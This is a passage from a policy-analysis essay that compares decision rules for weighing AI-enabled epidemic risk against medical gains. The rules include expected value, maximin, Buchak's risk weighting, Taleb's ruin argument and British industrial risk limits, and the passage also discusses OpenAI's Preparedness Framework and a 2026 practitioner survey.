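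Counting years of life narrows the gap. If 62 million people each lose the 1,400 years that Bostrom imagines, the total is 87 billion years. If a pandemic kills 8 billion people who would each have lived 40 more years, the total is 320 billion years, less than four times as many. But people killed by a pandemic might otherwise have lived to receive the cure. If they also lose 1,400 years each, the loss is again about 130 times the gain.

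In Jones's model, very large economic gains count for less if γ is 2, because even unlimited wealth then adds little to the value of a year of life. This shortens the tail of the economic gains without changing the tail of the deaths.

If neither losses nor gains had a limit, the expected loss and the expected gain could both be infinite, and the difference between them would be undefined. Setting limits makes the answer finite, but the choice of limits can also determine whether it is positive or negative. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with several limits on each side and check whether the same policy always comes out best.

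Some comparisons don't depend on how much rare, very large disasters raise the average death toll. Suppose AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. Suppose also that natural epidemics have a 1% yearly chance and the same average death toll, and that AI tools would cut their deaths by a tenth. The tools would save as many lives as lowering the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, so the harm is nine times the benefit whether the average epidemic kills 2.5 million people or 20 million. The average toll does matter when the analyst compares the added deaths with gains from cancer drugs or economic growth, which don't increase with the size of epidemics. The added risk would kill an average of 22,500 people a year at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and 180,000 a year at 20 million.

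Measures that limit the worst epidemics without slowing AI don't require comparing the two tails. With α at 0.5, lowering the largest possible toll from 8 billion to 800 million would save about 230,000 lives a year in expectation, however likely a cure for ageing is.

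## When to depart from expected value: precaution and limits on acceptable risk

Some philosophers and risk analysts think averages are the wrong basis for choices that could kill millions, because a few enormous disasters can determine the average. Many of them support some version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that favour avoiding grave harm even when its probability is small or unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that ordinary decision theory suits cases where people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Precautionary rules are partly a response to cases where people lack that information.

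An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a year of frontier progress raises the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.05%, as in Righetti's model, and that the epidemic kills 2.5 million people. Progress then adds 22,500 expected deaths. Suppose it also lowers deaths worldwide by 0.1%, saving 63,000 people. The risk is a published estimate for AI that helps attackers more than the laboratory trial found, while the gain is only an assumption. On these figures, expected value favours progress by 40,500 lives. It would favour a one-year delay only if each epidemic death counted more than 2.8 times as much as a death that progress prevents.

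### Comparing the worst outcomes

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it favours progress over delay. An attacker could start an epidemic without AI, so the worst outcome of either option includes an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, but with progress, medical gains save 63,000 people. Maximin favours delay only if AI makes the worst epidemic deadlier, as in Righetti's second scenario, where AI helps attackers find new pathogens and the top of the range for a single epidemic rises from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

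A closely related rule, minimax regret, gives the opposite answer. For each way events might turn out, the decision-maker works out how much worse each option does than the best choice in hindsight (its regret), then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If AI enables an attack that would not otherwise have happened, choosing progress leads to about 2.44 million more deaths than delay would have. If there is no attack, choosing delay leads to 63,000 more deaths than progress would have. Delay has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule favours it.

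Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both rules as expressions of precaution. He also recounts an argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that the precautionary principle, when stated precisely, is incoherent as a decision rule. The example shows that a government can't settle the question of delay just by promising to be cautious, though it doesn't prove Peterson's claim.

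In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under conditions that he takes from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner also requires the outcomes to be realistic. The AI example arguably meets the first condition, because Righetti's range for how often biologists would attempt an attack spans a factor of 100. It fails the second, because most people would care about 63,000 lives. Extra income in rich countries comes closer to meeting it, because further consumption adds less and less to people's lives. The third condition gives little support to delay, because delay still leaves some risk of the same epidemic. Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't apply to the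 example, though it might if AI brought mostly luxuries and also made far deadlier attacks possible.

*There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single decision rule can capture precaution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation as a better model. Gardiner could fairly reply that a rule for a few cases is still valuable if those cases are the most serious. But such a rule gives governments no guidance when people will die whichever option they choose.

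### When both options cost lives

This problem is central to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any step that could cause serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe. AI progress fails this test because it might enable an epidemic, and delay fails it because 63,000 people would die waiting for better medicine. Sunstein argues that the principle forbids both action and inaction, and that it seems to give guidance only when people overlook the risks on one side.

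One reply is that governments have a stricter duty not to cause deaths than to prevent them. This reply is weaker here than it might be for a polluting factory, because a government that orders a delay is also acting, and a terrorist who starts an epidemic is the one who causes the deaths.

Sunstein still supports some precaution. Under his catastrophic-harm precautionary principle, regulators should start with the expected value of a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. They should add the further losses that large disasters cause, such as social breakdown, and then pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do for insurance. If they can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, they may have reason to eliminate the worst of them, provided the precautions don't cost too much or create comparable dangers.

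In the example, progress still comes out ahead if we double the weight of epidemic deaths to allow for these extra losses and the margin, but tripling the weight would favour delay. The principle doesn't fix the size of the margin, so an analyst could choose one that gives the verdict they want. Stating the multiplier openly at least lets other people challenge it. A modest margin is much easier to defend when it is used to justify safeguards, because they involve far smaller sacrifices than a delay.

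### Risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that some risks should never be traded against gains. These are risks of ruin, meaning losses from which a system can't recover, as when a gambler loses everything and has to stop playing.

They argue first that small risks of ruin accumulate. A 1 in 10,000 risk may look reasonable, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and the chance approaches 100% with further repetition. Second, they argue that ruin lasts forever, so they treat the harm as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh it.

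Taleb and colleagues reserve this rule for harm that spreads through a whole system and could end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because an accident would be local and researchers have studied the risks extensively. They would invoke precaution for nuclear power in large quantities.

An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people wouldn't be ruin in this sense, since it would kill 0.03% of humanity and the world has recovered from much worse. The rule becomes relevant if AI could help someone cause extinction. By the figures Clancy took from the 2022 tournament, a century of exposure to engineered pathogens would bring a 0.016% chance of extinction according to superforecasters and 2.3% according to biorisk experts. If AI progress contributes any real share of that risk, the rule forbids it, regardless of the medicines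 it would bring.

Infinite harm is a problem for the rule because delay also carries some risk of extinction. Someone might create a pathogen without AI, or a pathogen might spread that better AI could have stopped. Expected harm is then infinite with or without delay, so it can't be used to rank the options. Taleb and colleagues treat some natural risks as practically zero because life has survived them for 3 billion years, but that record isn't evidence about engineered pathogens. Choosing the option with the lower probability of ruin would restore a ranking, but it would also justify any number of deaths from disease for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in that probability.

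The argument about accumulation also assumes that the risk doesn't fall quickly. If a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 halves every year, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000. So the argument is a better case for insisting that developers and governments keep reducing the risk than for banning progress.

Taleb and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that doubt about a model widens the range of possible outcomes and so raises the chance of ruin, especially when losses are heavy-tailed. Someone who thinks nobody can predict AI-enabled epidemics therefore has a reason to be more careful.

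### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, looks for a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight without letting the very worst one decide everything. Under her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, the analyst ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and calculates

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

- u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on.
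- P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the second worst, and so on.
- r is a function that shows how much weight the person gives to the better outcomes.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of something better gets a weight of only 25%. In Buchak's example, law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Expected utility slightly favours music, by 1 to 0.99. Squaring the probabilities favours law, by 0.98 to 0.1.

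Squaring is equivalent to drawing two futures at random and judging the option by the worse one. In the epidemic example, the chance that at least one draw contains an epidemic is 2.09% with progress and 0.30% with delay. Multiplying the difference by 2.5 million gives about 44,700 weighted deaths, roughly twice the unweighted figure but still fewer than the 63,000 lives saved. With r(p) = p³, the result is about 66,700, so the rule favours delay.

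Buchak argues that when policymakers don't know people's attitudes to risk, they should refuse, on their behalf, any risk that some reasonable person would refuse. But it is hard to say how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak considers it unreasonable to choose law school if music school offers a 98% chance of success. If we model caution by replacing each probability p with pⁿ, where a higher n means more caution, her example rules out only values of n above about 226, so it doesn't help us choose between n = 2 and n = 3. Buchak accepts that people won't converge on one attitude to risk. Still, her formula shows how much caution is needed to justify a delay, which the strong precautionary principle leaves vague.

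Buchak wants policies to respond to individuals' preferences, which raises a further difficulty in this example. If everyone shares the risk and the medical gains equally, a year of progress lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 205,000. Someone who cares only about whether they live or die will prefer that lower chance, whatever their attitude to risk. The case for delay must therefore rest on the extra harm of many people dying at once, or on an unequal division of gains and risks. Both are plausible, since epidemics can overwhelm hospitals and new medicines may mainly help the old.

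Buchak points out that attitudes to risk matter less when people repeat a gamble many times, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Epidemics are too rare for luck to even out much. With an added risk of 0.9 percentage points a year, there is a 91% chance that AI causes no additional epidemic in ten years.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Buchak's rule applies even when the probabilities are known exactly, whereas ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing them. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, many people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix of red and black, whichever colour they bet on.

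A common rule for such cases is to calculate each option's expected value under every probability that the evidence can't exclude, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the surveys described earlier set the range at 3,000 to 30,000 added deaths a year. Even 30,000 is less than the 63,000 lives saved, so the rule favours progress. If the range extends to the 303,000 added deaths at the top of Righetti's estimates, the rule favours delay. If the gain might be as low as 10,000 lives, the rule favours delay with either range.

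The choice of range can therefore decide the result, and one very worried expert can widen the range. A less extreme version of the rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst estimates. This prevents the worst estimate from deciding the result alone, but somebody still has to choose the weight. With a range from zero to 303,000 deaths, this version favors delay when the worst estimate has a weight above 21%.

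*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by paying more attention to bad outcomes than by disliking unknown probabilities. The example supports this view, because people would still have reason to worry about 2.5 million deaths even if researchers removed the ambiguity by establishing that AI adds exactly 0.9 percentage points to the risk.

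### Ignoring tiny probabilities

According to Hopster, scholars who work on the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility for the principle to apply. Without that restriction, anyone could block a policy by inventing a disaster. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it.

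It isn't obvious which probability to compare with such a limit. The added chance of an epidemic, 0.9% a year, is 90 times Buffon's limit, but each person's chance of being killed by it is about 1 in 370,000, far below the limit. Similarly, the superforecasters' extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 a year is below the limit, but the same risk over a century, 1 in 6,250, is above it. An analyst could get almost any danger below the limit by dividing it among enough people or years. To prevent this, the limit should apply to a policy's total effect on everyone over the whole period it affects.

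The reason to have any limit is to avoid what philosophers call fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of something valuable enough. Suppose the future could contain 10 quadrillion lives. If a delay reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 billion, it would save 100,000 lives in expectation, more than the 63,000 people who would die waiting. Nobody could measure a change that small, or even tell whether the delay made extinction more or less likely. If AI progress reduced the chance of extinction by the same amount, the calculation would favour progress just as strongly.

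Avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone can save 63,000 people for certain, and is offered instead a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand times as many. Accepting seems sensible, and so does accepting a similar offer after that. But after 20,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is only about 2 in a billion. Anyone unwilling to take that final gamble must either refuse one of these apparently excellent trades or deny that if each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

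The numbers in that argument soon exceed any possible population, so policymakers can avoid the worst of the problem by capping the value they count. The problem hardly matters in the epidemic example, where the risk is close to 1% and the death toll is in the millions, but it matters a great deal when an analyst adds the value of all future generations.

### Waiting in order to learn

A delay can also be worthwhile under ordinary expected value if people use the time to learn something before making a choice they can't undo. Releasing a model's weights is such a choice, because nobody can recall the copies.

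Suppose a new AI capability would save 63,000 lives a year for ten years, after which something better replaces it. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and adds 225,000 expected deaths a year, and a 90% chance that it adds none, so the average is again 22,500 deaths a year. Developers can release it now or wait a year, and waiting leaves nine years of benefits.

| Policy | Expected lives saved over ten years |
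|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 405,000 |
| Wait a year but learn nothing, then release | 364,500 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth, then release only if safe | 510,300 |
| Release now, learn the truth within a year and withdraw it if dangerous | 550,800 |

If release is irreversible, waiting a year saves about 105,000 lives on net, in expectation, when it reveals whether the capability is dangerous, and loses 40,500 when it reveals nothing. Waiting breaks even when the chance of finding out is about 28%. But if developers can withdraw the capability as soon as they discover the danger, they should release it now.

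Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a richer version of this problem, in which a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but might be disastrously misused. Society learns about the danger over time, and after a disaster some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because it also makes a disaster worse.

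Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt new technology too quickly when they don't bear all the losses from a disaster. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't the best policy. This supports holding back the riskiest uses of AI, such as detailed help with dangerous pathogens, while letting hospitals and ordinary firms go ahead.

Waiting produces information only if someone does the research. Developers would learn more from a trial of AI with trained biologists than from merely postponing a release for a year. They can learn some facts only once a model is in use, such as how many terrorists would try to exploit it. Even then, evidence can accumulate slowly. In the example, a dangerous capability would have a 9% chance of causing an epidemic each year. A year of use without an epidemic would lower the probability that the capability is dangerous only from 10% to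 9.2%, and ten such years would lower it to about 4%.

Learning is also worthless if no result would change the decision, or if another developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime. And sometimes developers can learn without delaying progress. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so developers could run a similar one before each major release.

### Limits from other industries

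Many regulators set a maximum acceptable risk before they compare costs and benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that industrial activities should not expose members of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. It considers risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

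The AI example falls in the middle range, at about 1 in 370,000 per person. By this standard, the risk is tolerable only if developers have adopted every reasonable safeguard.

The same guidance sets a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the probability of an accident that kills at least 50 people. The added risk in the example is 45 times that limit, for an event that would kill 50,000 times as many people. If safeguards removed 89% of the added risk, as experts expected of one package in the 2025 survey, the remainder would still be five times the limit.

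These limits apply to individual industrial sites, whereas the AI risk covers the whole world. Britain's nuclear regulator uses a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at any one site that would eventually kill 100 or more people. If 400 nuclear sites worldwide were each exactly at that limit, there would be a 0.4% chance of such an accident each year. That is almost half the added probability in the AI example, though a typical nuclear accident of this kind would kill far fewer people.

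Aviation regulators are stricter still about individual failures. They require any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. Engineers can estimate that probability by testing components and combining their failure rates. AI companies have no similar test for how many people will attempt a biological attack, so they mostly set limits on what their models can do.

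The main objection to fixed limits is that they ignore benefits. A limit could block a technology that saves millions of people while allowing a slightly safer one that helps nobody. The British system partly avoids this because regulators consider costs and benefits when a risk is below the upper limit. Above that limit, they would normally reject the activity even if its benefits were very large.

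### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of ..." in economic damage. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* also used the phrase "hundreds of billions". If each death is valued at $10 million, 3,000 deaths amount to a loss of $30 billion, so the economic threshold is probably several times higher than the one for deaths.

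The definition includes no probability, so it can't show whether a 0.9% yearly risk of an epidemic is acceptable. The framework relies on capability thresholds instead. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. How small the remaining risk must be is a matter of judgment.

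The High biology threshold compares a model with tools available in 2021, so a model still counts as High even if a rival has already released a similar one. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't show how much risk one more model adds today. The framework does let OpenAI adjust the required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time because it could find and exploit security flaws without supervision. The company responded with stronger safeguards for release. A month earlier, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it had paused some work and said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. New evidence may justify rewriting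 the framework, but a company that can change its own limits is less bound by them than a nuclear operator is by limits an outside regulator enforces.

### Whose acceptable risk?

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked US national-security practitioners to set such a limit. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published the survey in September 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

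The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, and 111 people completed the survey between April and July. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The researchers call this group a convenience sample and warn that it may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also chose the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions.

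| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Adding the first two rows gives the widely quoted 61% who put the risk at or above their own limit. But because the answers were ranges, people in the middle row may think the risk is somewhat below their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, but only 45% clearly said so. The 34 people who make up the 61% are less than a third of the full sample.

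The limits varied widely. About 35% of those who answered that question would accept only a risk below 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to choose. Righetti's range implies that about one epidemic in 20 would kill more than 10 million people, so an added epidemic risk of 0.9 percentage points a year would mean about a 1.07% chance of a disaster that large over 24 years. That is just above the strictest group's limit and well below the 5% that others would accept.

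The survey covers every AI cause, so the 61% doesn't measure concern about misuse alone, although 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national security. The survey also doesn't show support for a one-year delay. In the example, removing one year of exposure would lower the risk through 2050 only from 1.07% to 1.03%, so someone who thinks the risk is too high would gain much more from lasting safeguards than from a delay.

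### Verdicts on the example

| Rule | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Proceed | Counting epidemic deaths more than 2.8 times |
| Maximin | Proceed | AI making the worst epidemic much deadlier |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Medical gains above 1.25 million lives |
| Gardiner's version of maximin | Doesn't apply | Gains that people could easily give up, and a far deadlier worst case |
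| Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle | Proceed if epidemic deaths count double, delay if triple | The size of the margin |
| Taleb and colleagues' rule against ruin | Doesn't apply to 2.5 million deaths | A genuine added risk of extinction, which would favour delay |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | Proceed | More caution, such as r(p) = p³ |
| Ambiguity aversion | Proceed with the surveys' range, delay with Righetti's | The range of estimates, or doubt about the gains |
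| Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | Proceed, as under expected value | Counting epidemic deaths more than 2.8 times |
| Waiting to learn, if release is irreversible | Delay if the chance of learning the truth exceeds 28% | A way to withdraw the capability, or no useful research |
| British limit for individual risk | Tolerable with all reasonable safeguards | A risk about 37 times higher |
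| British limit for large accidents | Unacceptable | Safeguards that remove about 98% of the added risk |
| Survey respondents' own limits | Unacceptable to the strictest group, acceptable to those who allow 5% | Whose limit the government adopts |
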